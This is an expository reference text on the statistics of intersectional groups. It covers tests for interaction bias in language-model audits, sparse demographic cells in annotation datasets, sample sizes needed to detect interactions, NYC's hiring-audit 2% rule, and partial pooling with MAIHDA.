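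### A test that plain addition can pass

Audits for intersectional bias in language models also usually compare a combination of attributes with each of its parts. They measure how a model treats a person whose attributes it has been given, rather than what people think. An audit typically reports a combination as intersectional if it fares worse than each attribute does alone. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) showed in *LLM GerryMandering* that a combination can meet this criterion even when its attributes don't interact.

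Their example is a model that estimates how anxious and how depressed a described person is. It rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. A Muslim woman gets both increases. Anxiety and depression are separate scales, so the two shifts are at right angles, and her distance from the Hindu man is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. This is larger than either shift alone, so the audit reports intersectional bias, although the model has only added the gender and religion biases together.

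Rahul and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens. Let *u* be the longer of two shifts and *v* the shorter. If they simply add, the combination lies farther out than *u* alone whenever the following expression is positive:

$$\|u+v\|^2 - \|u\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + 2\,u \cdot v$$

It is always positive when the shifts are at right angles or point in broadly the same direction. For shifts of equal length, it is positive at any angle below 120 degrees, so only strongly opposed shifts make it zero or negative.

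In those cases, the test can miss a real interaction. Suppose that, compared with a Hindu man, being a woman adds 3 points to an anxiety score and being Muslim subtracts 4. Without an interaction, a Muslim woman would score 1 point below the Hindu man. If an interaction lowers her score by another 1.5 points, she scores 2.5 below him. This gap is still smaller than the Muslim man's 4 points, so the test doesn't detect the interaction.

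### Measuring the distance from the sum

The researchers' alternative measures how far a combination lies from the sum itself. They fit a regression in which every value of every attribute has its own effect and there are no interactions. For each described person, they subtract the regression's prediction from the model's actual scores, which gives a leftover *r*. They then take the average leftover, $\bar{r}_{ab}$, of everyone who shares attributes *a* and *b*. The length of this average is the *additive residual distance*:

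$$\delta_{ab} = \|\bar{r}_{ab}\|$$

This distance is zero for the Muslim woman in the first example. In the second example, it would be 1.5 if the regression had recovered the separate effects exactly.

Chance alone makes the distance larger than zero, so the researchers also need to know how large it gets when the attributes don't interact. Many audits estimate this by shuffling the identity labels among the described people. Shuffling removes any interaction, but it also removes the separate effects of gender and religion. Almost any real effect of identity then looks unusual in comparison, even without an interaction.

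Rahul and colleagues instead keep each person's additive prediction and randomly flip the sign of the leftover. Where two attributes interact, the leftovers in that group tend to have the same sign. Flipping about half of them makes them cancel out but leaves the ordinary effects intact. They repeat this 2,000 times and adjust for group size. They flag a combination only if its score exceeds the highest score across all combinations in at least 95% of the repetitions. The chance of any false flag in the whole search should then be about 5%.

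The methods were tested on 150 artificial datasets, built from language models' real answers so that every attribute had its own effect but none interacted. Interactions of known size were also added to see how many each method would find.

| What the test measures | What it compares with | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than each part | Shuffled labels | 66.1 | 48% |
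| Worse than each part | Flipped leftovers | 0.03 | 32% |
| Distance from the sum | Flipped leftovers | 0.09 | 84% |

In the second row, better comparison data almost eliminate the usual test's false alarms, but the test still misses two thirds of the real interactions because it measures the wrong distance. The new method's 84% is probably too high, because the researchers planted interactions in combinations that their test had already flagged in real answers. They acknowledge that this favours the method.

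### Which combinations survived

The real audit used descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indians who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. Each description placed the person in a short everyday scene, such as waiting for a ferry. Thirteen open language models answered 82 questionnaire items about each person, for example whether the person is the life of the party.

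Of 738 pairs of attribute values, the usual test flagged an average of 52 per model (7.1%), while the new test flagged 22 (3.0%). Only about nine pairs appeared on both lists, so the usual test was too lenient and also often flagged the wrong combinations.

One of the two pairings of attributes that stand out is gender identity with sexual orientation, which makes up less than 2% of the tested combinations but a third of all flags. The models rated queer transgender people as more extraverted and less anxious than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict. The effects were small. A typical model's anxiety rating was 0.28 points below the sum on a scale from 0 to 21, and this drop weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts. Rahul and colleagues confirmed the interaction itself in all 13 models by changing only the two labels in otherwise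 identical descriptions.

The other pairing is caste with class, where the main test found little because many combinations had too few descriptions. When the researchers changed only the labels, from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor working class, they found a clear interaction in 12 of the 13 models. A combination that the main test didn't flag may therefore still not be additive. The flags are also uncertain, since only about half of them reappeared in a fresh sample of descriptions.

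The test is less reliable for whole-number answers, which most rating studies collect. Rahul and colleagues point out that rounding can create an interaction that was not in the hidden scores. Suppose a questionnaire records a hidden score of 3.1 as 3, and each of two attributes raises the hidden score by 0.3. A person with one attribute has a hidden score of 3.4, which is still recorded as 3, but a person with both has 3.7, which is recorded as 4. On rounded artificial data, the new test raised at least one false flag in 20% of datasets instead of the intended 5%. That figure excludes combinations where rounding alone creates a detectable interaction; counting them as errors raises it to 40%. The published alternatives did worse, with false flags in at least 73% of datasets.

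These results describe language models, and the same attributes may combine differently in people. Rahul and colleagues suggest giving human respondents the same questionnaires as a next step. DIVE's evenly sized groups would also suit their test, but the rounding problem would affect its five-point harm ratings.

### Different scales, different interactions

Rounding is one case of a more general difficulty, since whether two effects add depends on the scale. Suppose 10% of a reference group agree with a statement, and either of two attributes alone raises this to 20%. For people with both attributes, adding percentage points predicts 30%, while doubling the rate for each attribute predicts 40%. Logistic regression, which adds effects on the logarithm of the odds, predicts 36%. If the true figure is 36%, the interaction is 6 points on the first scale, −4 points on the second and zero on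 the third.

The choice of scale matters less when effects are small. Rennard and Xypolopoulos added percentage points and argue that, for typical shifts of 4 to 9 points, another common scale would give nearly the same answer. Homan and colleagues used a scale on which effects are added before the model converts them into probabilities of "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe", so their interactions can't be compared directly with those in the Pew data. For a developer, the relevant scale is the one on which the proposed model adds its effects. A neural network that adds demographic embeddings and then passes the sum through further layers can already produce some interactions in its final ratings.

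Attributes can have additive effects in every pair but not in larger combinations. In the earlier additive example, average ratings were 3.5 for Black women, 3.1 for Black men, 2.9 for white women and 2.5 for white men. If young Black women and young white men rated comments 0.6 above their group's average and their older counterparts 0.6 below it, with the reverse for Black men and white women, the averages for every pair of attributes would still be exactly additive. But a model that only adds effects would be wrong by 0.6 in all eight groups. The additivity test on the Pew data covered only pairs, so it would not have detected this pattern.

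Predicting individuals is harder still. If half of Black women rate a comment 5 and the other half rate it 2, an additive model can predict their average of 3.5 exactly and still be wrong about every one of them. Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that their finding about group averages does not rule out strong interactions when predicting individuals. Near-additivity is therefore more reassuring for a pollster who needs the proportions in a group than for a developer who has to predict one person's rating.

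Both teams of researchers say they use a narrower, statistical definition than Crenshaw's, and neither the survey result nor the audit tests her account of how institutions treat people. An interaction is also not necessarily harmful. The additive residual distance is the same whether a language model rates queer transgender people as less anxious than the sum predicts or more anxious by the same amount.

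## How quickly do the data run out when attributes are combined?

Most rating datasets have only a few people per cell when divided by four or five attributes, and many cells contain just one. Each added attribute multiplies the number of cells by its number of values, while the number of people stays the same. DIVE, the image-safety dataset, divides its 637 raters by gender, age and ethnicity into 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 cells, with an average of about 21 people per cell. If it also recorded four levels of education, there would be 120 cells, with an average of about five people. Adding three political affiliations would make 360 cells, with an average of fewer than two. One more yes-or-no question would make 720 cells, more than the number of raters.

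### People per combination

The five datasets that Xu and colleagues used to train DEM-MoE have already reached this point. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Attributes | Annotators | Combinations observed | Annotators per combination | Ratings per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 6 | 17,172 | 2,523 | 6.8 | 31 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 4 | 123 | 48 | 2.6 | 350 |
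| Politeness | 5 | 506 | 293 | 1.7 | 49 |
| Offensiveness | 5 | 262 | 177 | 1.5 | 50 |
| Doctor-patient conversations | 8 | 589 | 478 | 1.2 | 13 |

The toxicity dataset has 140 times as many annotators as DICES, but fewer than three times as many per combination of attributes, because it records more attributes and includes more kinds of people.

Even these averages overstate how much data there is for rare combinations, because they leave out every combination that nobody in the sample has and don't show how unevenly people are spread over the rest. The 589 annotators in the doctor-patient data cover 478 combinations. Counting one annotator for each combination leaves 111, so at most 111 combinations can have a second member and at least 367 (77%) have exactly one. By the same reasoning, at least 92 of the 177 combinations in the offensiveness data have exactly one member.

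Larger samples have the same problem. If a sample of 1,000 people has three unrelated yes-or-no attributes, each with a minority of 10%, the eight cells hold 125 people on average. But 729 people are in the majority on all three attributes, three cells have 81 people each, three have 9 each, and the cell for people in all three minorities has one.

### Many ratings from few people

A developer might hope that a few people who each rate hundreds of items can make up for the missing ones. They can't, because more ratings from one person mostly reveal more about that person. Suppose *m* people from a cell each rate *n* items. Their personal averages vary with a standard deviation of *b*, and each person's ratings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of *w*. The standard error of the cell's average is then

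$$\sqrt{\frac{b^2}{m} + \frac{w^2}{mn}}$$

Extra ratings from the same people shrink only the second term. If *b* is 0.6 and *w* is 1, two people who each rate 350 items give a standard error of 0.43 points. Twenty people who each rate five items give 0.17 points with a seventh as many ratings. The 700 ratings from two people give an estimate about as precise as seven or eight ratings from as many different people. If a cell contains only one person, its data cannot separate what is typical of the group from what is peculiar to that person.

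Counting ratings instead of people can therefore mislead. DICES has almost 900 ratings per combination and the toxicity data has 213, but the DICES ratings come from far fewer people. Xu and colleagues attribute part of DEM-MoE's success on toxicity to the density of the toxicity ratings, and compare the 213 per combination with 44 for politeness. The 44 seems to be wrong because the totals for politeness and offensiveness were swapped. The paper lists 3,718 emails in the politeness data with an average of 6.74 ratings each, or about 25,000 ratings, but gives 25,042 as the total for offensiveness. With that total, politeness would have 85 ratings per combination.

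Having few people per cell also makes a model harder to test. In four of the five datasets, 85% to 92% of annotators appear in both the training and test data. A model could predict a rare cell well by learning the habits of the one or two people in it, then fail on a new person with the same attributes.

The data are even sparser for individual items. DIVE has about 32 ratings per image across 30 cells, so usually only one person from a cell has rated a given image. In the toxicity data, about five people rated each comment, so more than 99% of the observed combinations have no rating for it.

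### Why interactions need so many more people

Detecting an interaction takes many more people than detecting a difference between two broad groups. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derived the number in the title from a simple case. Suppose *N* people divide equally into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each gives one rating, and the standard deviation within every cell is σ. The gender gap for the whole sample, known as a *main effect*, compares two averages that each come from half the people. Its standard error is

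$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

To measure the interaction, an analyst subtracts the gender gap among white raters from the gap among Black raters. This takes four averages, each from a quarter of the people, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the interaction with the same relative precision as the main effect takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

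For example, suppose σ is 1 and women rate a comment 0.5 points above men among Black raters but only 0.3 above them among white raters. The overall gap is 0.4 and the interaction is 0.2. A study needs 196 people for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and 3,136 for the same chance of detecting the interaction. With only 196 people, it would detect the interaction about 10% of the time. When it did, its estimate would average about 0.7, more than three times the true value, because only an exaggerated estimate would be statistically significant.

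Of the five datasets in the table, only the toxicity data have more than 3,136 annotators. Real samples are also rarely balanced, and if one rater in ten were Black, the study would need about 8,700 people. Adding a third attribute to the interaction doubles the standard error again, so detecting a three-way interaction of 0.1 points would take about 50,000 people even in a balanced sample.

The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Gelman's 2023 explanation of *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* works through other cases. If the gender gaps were 0.6 and 0.2, the interaction would equal the main effect and the factor would be 4. If they were 0.8 and zero, the factor would be 1. The invented ratings at the start of this reference have gaps of 0.8 and zero, so their interaction is unusually large. (The interaction of 0.2 given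 there is the difference between the two gaps divided by four, and dividing by a constant doesn't change the sample size needed.) An interaction a quarter the size of the main effect needs 64 times as many people, and the near-additive answers in the Pew surveys suggest that small interactions are common.

Gelman advises researchers to stop expecting near-certainty about interactions. He doesn't conclude that they should ignore interactions or assume that interactions are zero. The calculation doesn't generally apply to methods such as partial pooling, which pull noisy estimates towards a prediction.

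Estimating a cell's average rating takes fewer people than estimating how much of that average is interaction. With σ at 1, about 96 people are enough to estimate the average to within 0.2 points. But getting 96 people in each of the 2,523 combinations in the toxicity data would still require more than 240,000 people.

### Recruiting for rare cells

Data collectors can fill small cells by setting a quota for each one or by oversampling, which means recruiting more people from a rare group than its share of the population. Rastogi and colleagues did this for DIVE, recruiting 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 cells through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their main results exclude participants who failed attention checks. Each participant received $22.50 for about 50 images, for a total of roughly $16,000 before any fees or staff time.

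The same quotas with four levels of education would cost about $65,000, and adding three political affiliations would raise the total to almost $200,000. The size of the panel also limits recruitment. If a cell makes up 0.5% of a panel, the panel needs at least 4,800 members to fill a quota of 24, even if every eligible member agrees to take part. Rastogi and colleagues limited DIVE to two genders because they could not otherwise have recruited equal numbers for every cell.

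DICES used fewer raters than DIVE but collected more ratings from each. All 123 of its raters judged all 350 conversations, which produced 43,050 ratings. DIVE has 31,980 ratings from five times as many people. The DICES design gives a detailed picture of each person and makes raters easy to compare, since they all saw the same material. DIVE provides more information about each demographic cell because it has more raters.

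Quotas set for one attribute at a time can leave some combinations of attributes empty. A sample could be half women and half Black without containing a single Black woman. For the doctor-patient data, Xu and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of men and women and of four racial categories, but they also recorded six other attributes, including occupation and trust in doctors, and ended up with 1.2 annotators per combination. Quotas also do not make a sample representative in other respects. Xu and colleagues note that Prolific participants tend to be younger, more educated and more comfortable with technology than the general population.

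Oversampling also means that the raw average no longer describes the population. Wu and Bodhwani explain that an analyst can correct this by weighting each group's result by its share of the population, provided the groups don't overlap and together include everyone. Suppose a study recruits 100 people from a group that makes up 90% of the population and 100 from a group that makes up the other 10%. After weighting, its estimate for the whole population is only as precise as one from 122 people sampled at random, although its estimate for the smaller group is more precise than a random sample of 200 would usually give.

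Wu and Bodhwani warn that a dataset with demographic fields may still have too few people to support estimates for combined groups. They recommend reporting the size of each cell and comparing coarse and fine estimates on the same questions.

### Privacy, refusals and "other"

Publishing results for small cells can expose the people in them. The average of a one-person cell is that person's answer, and in a two-person cell each member can use the average to work out the other's answer. Publishing individual records is riskier. If the doctor-patient records were public, someone who knew that a colleague had taken part might find the colleague's record by age, gender, race, education and occupation, and learn how much the colleague trusts doctors. Being unique in a sample doesn't necessarily identify someone, since thousands of people outside the sample may share the same attributes. The risk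 is greatest when an outsider knows who took part, or when a combination is rare in the whole population.

A common safeguard, *k-anonymity*, requires each combination of identifying attributes in the released data to match at least *k* people. With *k* set to 5, four of the five datasets in the table would fail if all their attributes counted as identifying, because they average fewer than five people per combination. To make them pass, their owners would have to merge combinations or delete records, losing the detail that a model of combined groups needs. Even then, if all five people with the same combination gave the same answer, anyone who could identify a person as one of the five would know that person's answer.

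Refusals shrink the cells further. If 95% of people answer each of eight demographic questions, and refusals are independent of each other, only 66% answer all eight. The other third can't be assigned to a cell that combines all eight attributes. Dropping them also biases the sample if people in small or stigmatised groups are more likely to refuse, perhaps because they fear being identified.

Data collectors often put rare answers in a category such as "other", but its members may have little in common. An "other" gender category can combine non-binary and intersex people whose experiences differ greatly. The label can also hide a recognisable group. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 97% of people who chose "Other" as their race in the 2000 US census also described themselves as Hispanic.

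Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training models on people in this racial category: keeping it as a separate group, leaving its members out, or moving each of them to the racial group of the most similar person in the data. In predicting employment, keeping the group separate was often most accurate for its members. In predicting income, no method was consistently best, and moving people worked better than keeping a separate group for two of the algorithms. Wang and colleagues advise extreme caution about reassigning people even where it improves accuracy, because it could put a non-binary person into a gender they have rejected.

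### New York's 2% exemption

New York City's regulation of hiring software includes a rule for small cells. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the detailed rule took effect on 5 July 2023.

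The current text of *The Rules of the City of New York* requires separate results for each sex, for seven racial or ethnic categories and for the 14 combinations of the two. For each category, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the category's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any category. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must still give that category's number of applicants, its selection rate and the reason for the exclusion. The audit must also count the people whose sex or race is unknown.

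DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lists the 2% exemption among the changes that followed public comments, and *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes it as consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection. Under the text in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, employers with too little data may combine their records with those of other employers, or use test data if the records can't support a statistically significant audit. Whether employers comply is less clear. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025.

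In the rule's worked example, three of the 14 combined cells each contain less than 2% of the 2,571 applicants: 32 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, 24 Native American or Alaska Native men and 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. The last group has an impact ratio of 0.789, the lowest of the 14 and the only one below the four-fifths threshold. The exemption would let an auditor omit this ratio, although a reader could recalculate it from the published selection rates. The ratio is also very weak evidence, because the tool selected 7 of the 17 women and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

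A percentage is a poor test of whether a cell is too small, because precision depends on the number of people in it. The rule's second example has 168 applicants, and two of its cells have only four people each. Each of those cells makes up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor must calculate its impact ratio. In an audit of 10,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a cell of 199 people, even though that is enough to estimate a selection rate of 50% to within about 7 percentage points.

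## How can estimates for small groups borrow from larger ones?

A cell with only three people still belongs to larger groups with hundreds. To estimate how Black women rate a comment, an analyst could average the ratings of the three Black women in the sample, which would be right on average but very noisy. Or the analyst could use the additive prediction, which draws on everyone's ratings but leaves out anything specific to Black women. *Partial pooling* combines the two estimates, giving the cell's own data more weight as the number of people in it grows. Statisticians developed the method decades before anyone built a demographic neural network, and it provides a benchmark for what such a network could learn about a small cell.

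### How much weight three people deserve

The underlying model treats the rating of person *i* in cell *j* as a sum of four parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_j + u_j + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall mean and $a_j$ adds up the effects of the cell's attributes, so $\mu + a_j$ is the additive prediction. The cell's interaction is $u_j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the person's distance from the cell's true average. Interactions vary from cell to cell with variance τ², and people vary within a cell with variance σ². If the $n_j$ people in a cell have an average rating of $\bar{y}_j$, the partially pooled estimate is

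$$(\mu + a_j) + w_j\,(\bar{y}_j - \mu - a_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_j}$$

The weight $w_j$ increases as real variation between cells (τ²) grows relative to the noise in this cell's average (σ²/n). The estimate moves from the additive prediction at a weight of zero to the cell's raw average at a weight of one.

In the invented ratings at the start of this reference, the additive prediction for Black women was 3.5 and their true average was 3.7. All four interactions were 0.2 in size, so we set τ to 0.2, and we set σ to 0.9. The last three columns give the typical (root-mean-square) distance from 3.7 over repeated samples, assuming the analyst knows the additive prediction exactly.

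| Black women in sample | Weight | Expected estimate | Error, partial pooling | Error, raw average | Error, additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13 | 3.53 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 3.62 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 0.94 | 3.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Partial pooling clearly beats both the raw average and ignoring the interaction only for medium-sized groups. In a group of three people, it is far better than the raw average but barely better than ignoring the interaction, while in a group of 300 the raw average is already good enough.

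The weight also equals *n* / (*n* + σ²/τ²), so the cell's own data get half the weight when *n* equals σ²/τ², which is about 20 people in this example. The five datasets used for DEM-MoE average between 1.2 and 6.8 annotators per combination. If their ratings varied as in this example, the weights would be between 0.06 and 0.25, and even a well-designed estimator would rely mostly on the additive prediction.

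An analyst has to estimate τ from the data, by taking the spread of the cells around their additive predictions and subtracting the spread that sampling noise alone would produce. If nothing is left, the estimate is zero and every cell gets its additive prediction. A useful estimate needs many cells, and a two-by-two table isn't enough because its four interactions are always the same size and so provide only one number. In a neural network, a developer can do something roughly similar by penalising the parameters that belong to a single cell, which keeps them near zero until there is enough data to move them.

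The *n* in the formula is the number of people, not ratings. In the previous section's example, two people each rated 350 items. The correct weight for them is 0.18, but an analyst who treated their 700 ratings as coming from 700 people would use 0.95. Including a separate term for each rater, as Homan and colleagues' models do, prevents this mistake.

### MAIHDA and its two models

Health researchers who use partial pooling to study intersectional inequality call the method *MAIHDA*, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy. "Discriminatory accuracy" means how well a person's cell predicts their outcome. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the method on simulated blood-sugar readings for 33,000 people in 384 cells, each a combination of sex,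 race, education, income and age.

The analyst fits two models. Model 1 contains only the overall mean, a deviation for each cell and a deviation for each person. It yields the *variance partition coefficient*, the share of all variation that lies between cells:

$$\text{VPC} = \frac{\tau_1^2}{\tau_1^2 + \sigma^2}$$

In the tutorial's data this was 9.4%, so even knowing every cell's true average would explain less than a tenth of the variation between individuals.

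Model 2 adds the separate effects of the attributes, so each cell's deviation is now its interaction. The between-cell variance in the tutorial fell from 9.33 to 0.80. The *proportional change in variance* measures the additive part of the differences between cells:

$$\text{PCV} = \frac{\tau_1^2 - \tau_2^2}{\tau_1^2} = 91.4\%$$

An ordinary regression with every possible interaction would need 384 coefficients to describe these cells. Model 2 needs 13, plus one variance that measures how much the 384 interactions differ.

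The two models pull small cells towards different values. *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy* (Leckie, Bell and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the reading scores of 5,451 German pupils, divided into 40 cells. One cell held just three pupils, immigrant boys whose parents had less education but high-status jobs, and their average score was 362. Model 1 pulled this average towards the overall mean of 478, giving an estimate of 438. Model 2 pulled it towards the cell's additive prediction of 463, giving 458. Model 2's estimate is 96 points above the simple average, almost a full standard deviation of pupils' scores. Leckie and colleagues recommend Model 2 because an additive prediction is usually closer to the truth than the overall mean.

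Hutchinson, Darko and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*, applied the method to about 450,000 British adults in 320 cells defined by income, neighbourhood deprivation, sex, ethnicity and age. The table compares two of their outcomes with the other two datasets. The last column, calculated from the published variances, shows how many people a cell needs before its own data get half the weight.

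| Outcome | Variation between cells | Additive part of it | People for half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar (simulated) | 9.4% | 91% | 113 |
| Reading score | 15.9% | 91% | 62 |
| Body mass index | 6.5% | 73% | 54 |
| Fat mass index | 25.2% | 97% | 86 |

The same people in the same cells gave very different results for body mass index (BMI) and for fat mass index, which leaves out muscle and other lean tissue. Additivity therefore depends on the outcome as well as the population, so the nearly additive answers to the Pew surveys don't show that toxicity ratings are additive too. For all four outcomes, a cell also needs many more people to reach half weight than the 20 in the invented example, because the interactions are smaller relative to the differences between individuals.

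In the BMI result, the gap between Black and white people differed by sex, which an additive model would miss. Among people under 55 with high incomes in the least deprived neighbourhoods, separate effects alone put Black women 1.48 BMI points above white women, and Black men 1.49 points above white men. With interactions included, the gap was 2.21 points for women and 0.40 for men, so a single effect of ethnicity would have been too small for women and too large for men.

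Summary shares can also miss a single exception. Evans and colleagues point out that the proportional change in variance would still be close to 100% if 383 of 384 cells were additive and one was not. They advise looking at each cell's estimated interaction as well.

### A dispute about the baseline

The most detailed criticism of MAIHDA, *Math versus meaning in MAIHDA* (Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues, 2020), concerns the meaning of the method's additive part. The method's originators replied in *Multilevel versus Single-Level Regression for the Analysis of Multilevel Information* (Evans, Leckie and Merlo, 2020). According to that reply, the critics accepted the mathematics and the estimates of each cell's average, but objected to using the word "interaction" for the part the main effects don't explain. They argued that the main effects in MAIHDA describe an artificial population in which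 every cell is the same size, so a departure from them has no clear meaning. They preferred ordinary regression, with a penalty on its coefficients where cells are small.

Both sides used a simulated example in which two attributes each add 1 point to an outcome, and having both adds 1 more. The second attribute is present in 70% of people. An ordinary regression without an interaction term estimates the first attribute's effect as 1.7, because 70% of people with that attribute also get the extra point. MAIHDA estimates 1.5, because the second attribute is present in half of the cells. Both estimates are valid, and they differ because the regression averages over people while MAIHDA averages over cells.

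In their reply, Evans and colleagues argued that an average over people mostly reflects the majority, which is what intersectional research tries to avoid. They also corrected the critics' claim that MAIHDA weights all cells equally. It weights each cell by how precisely it can be estimated from the data. The two weightings looked identical in the critics' simulations because even the smallest cells had more than 1,000 people.

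A reanalysis of BMI data from 32,788 Americans forced the main effects to match those from an ordinary regression, and the estimated interactions correlated at 0.98 with the original ones. Holman and Walker (2020), who favour the method, concluded in *Understanding unequal ageing* that the models need careful interpretation but have clear advantages.

The choice of baseline would matter in the invented ratings if the groups differed in size. The figures so far, with every interaction at 0.2, weight all four cells equally. Suppose instead that nine in ten women and nine in ten men are white, and that every person counts equally. The best additive fit for Black women drops to 3.34 and their interaction grows to 0.36, while the interactions for white women and white men shrink to 0.04. This second baseline puts almost all of the error on the minority. It also gives partial pooling a worse starting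 point for small cells, whose estimates will stay close to the baseline.

MAIHDA protects least against this when cells are small. The simulations in the reply show that its baseline moves from an average over cells, each counted equally, towards an average over people as samples get smaller and as less of the variation lies between cells. A neural network trained to minimise its average error over all ratings also favours the majority, unless its developer gives rare cells extra weight.

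### Does shrinkage erase real differences?

*Shrinkage*, which pulls a small cell's estimate towards a prediction, can hide the group an intersectional analysis was meant to reveal. With three Black women in the sample, partial pooling removes 87% of their real difference from the additive prediction. Only three of Hutchinson and colleagues' 320 cells had fewer than ten people, and all three were Black men in the least deprived neighbourhoods. Their published variances give the smallest of these cells, with six men, a weight of 0.10. The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated interactions for such groups.

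More attributes make the problem much worse. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, combined eight attributes in a survey of over 42,000 people at European research organisations. Of the 1,127 non-empty cells, 39% contained one person. Humbert warns that estimates for such cells are pulled towards the overall mean and provide little information about the group. The minimum cell sizes she found in the literature range from about 5 to 50 people. No single threshold can be right, because the weight given to a cell's own data depends on how large the interactions are.

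Defenders of shrinkage reply that the raw average would mostly be noise. If the true average for Black women is 3.7, the raw average of a sample of three would wrongly put them below the additive prediction of 3.5 about 35% of the time. In the German data, fourteen boys from non-immigrant families, with less educated parents in high-status jobs, scored on average 42 points below their additive prediction of 505. Model 2 kept only 8 points of that gap. The gap may be real, but it is only 1.7 standard errors, and if every cell were exactly additive, about four of the 40 would still show a gap at least that large by chance.

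This reply is sound for cells in general but not for every cell. In the three-person example, shrinkage beats the raw average unless the true interaction is larger than 0.59. If interactions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, about one cell in 300 has an interaction that large. But the calculation assumes that interactions are typically the same size in small cells as in large ones. If a group is rare in the data because it is stigmatised, and the stigma also makes its experience unusual, the τ estimated from larger cells will be too low for it. Three members are too few to tell whether this has happened.

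In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) measured who gains and who loses when the same formula is applied to individual raters. The study used reward models, which score a chatbot's replies by how much people would like them. Raj fitted an adjustment for how each of 1,394 people used a 0–100 rating scale, then pulled each adjustment towards the average (partial pooling). The typical error was 25.5 points with one adjustment for everyone, 23.7 with a separate one for each person, and 23.3 with partial pooling, but partial pooling made the results worse for 28.1% of raters.

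Estimates for people with few ratings are pulled hardest toward the average, and Raj warns that these people may disproportionately come from under-represented populations. He recommends checking the results for minority raters separately. Adjusting by demographic cell could not have replaced the personal adjustments in this study. Of six attributes, including age, region and politics, only gender was detectably related to the personal adjustments, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in people's baseline scores.

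Reporting the uncertainty answers much of the objection. For three Black women, the model's 95% interval around 3.53 runs from about 3.16 to 3.90, which includes the true average of 3.7. Publishing only "3.53" would imply that the group is ordinary, when there is too little data to tell.

### When the method finds an interaction

In simulations, Model 2 has consistently estimated cell averages more accurately than raw averages do. Leckie and colleagues summarise several, including two from 2022 by Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer in which MAIHDA was more accurate for both continuous and yes-or-no outcomes, especially in small cells. These three were among the four critics in the 2020 dispute, but their objection was to the interpretation of the interactions, so the later results don't contradict it. Evans and colleagues add that estimates were still accurate when simulated cells averaged only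 about ten people, but that nobody has thoroughly tested how far this generalises.

Leckie and colleagues also derived formulas for how widely the estimated averages spread. Suppose 15% of the variation lies between cells, 90% of that is additive and each cell has ten people. The variance of the raw averages is then 57% higher than the true variance between cells, because it includes sampling noise. The variance of the estimates is 36% too low under Model 1 and 8.5% too low under Model 2. These results favour Model 2 because they assume it correctly describes the population, although Leckie and colleagues argue that it is closer to most real data than the alternatives.

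Partial pooling can estimate averages accurately and still miss real interactions. In the running example, the true interaction for Black women is 0.2 and the additive prediction is known. An analyst who reports an interaction only when the model's 95% interval excludes zero would almost never detect this one with three people. The chance is about 9% with 30 people, 53% with 100 and 97% with 300. A conventional test on the raw average of 30 people would detect it 23% of the time, but would also report an interaction in 5% of cells that have none, compared with about 1% for partial pooling. An analyst searching hundreds of cells may prefer to miss more real interactions in exchange for fewer false ones.

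The published studies fit this pattern. In the German data, where half of the cells had 93 pupils or fewer, only one of 40 interactions was statistically significant. Hutchinson and colleagues had an average of about 1,400 people per cell and found significant interactions for BMI in 79 of 320 cells. A lack of significant interactions in a small rating dataset is therefore weak evidence that the ratings are additive.

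Omitting the main effects weakens the protection against false positives. In *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, Bell, Holman and Jones (2019) ran simulations mostly without interactions and found fewer false positives with Model 2 than with Model 1 or raw averages. If a model omits a real gender effect, that effect ends up in every cell's deviation, so the deviations are no longer independent. Model 2 can still produce false positives, since Rahul and colleagues found that MAIHDA did so in their audit simulations.

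### A model's error rate is an estimate too

Testing a model on a small cell raises the same problem. If a classifier is right about all eight test subjects from a rare cell, its measured error rate is zero, but a classifier with a true error rate of 20% would get all eight right about one time in six.

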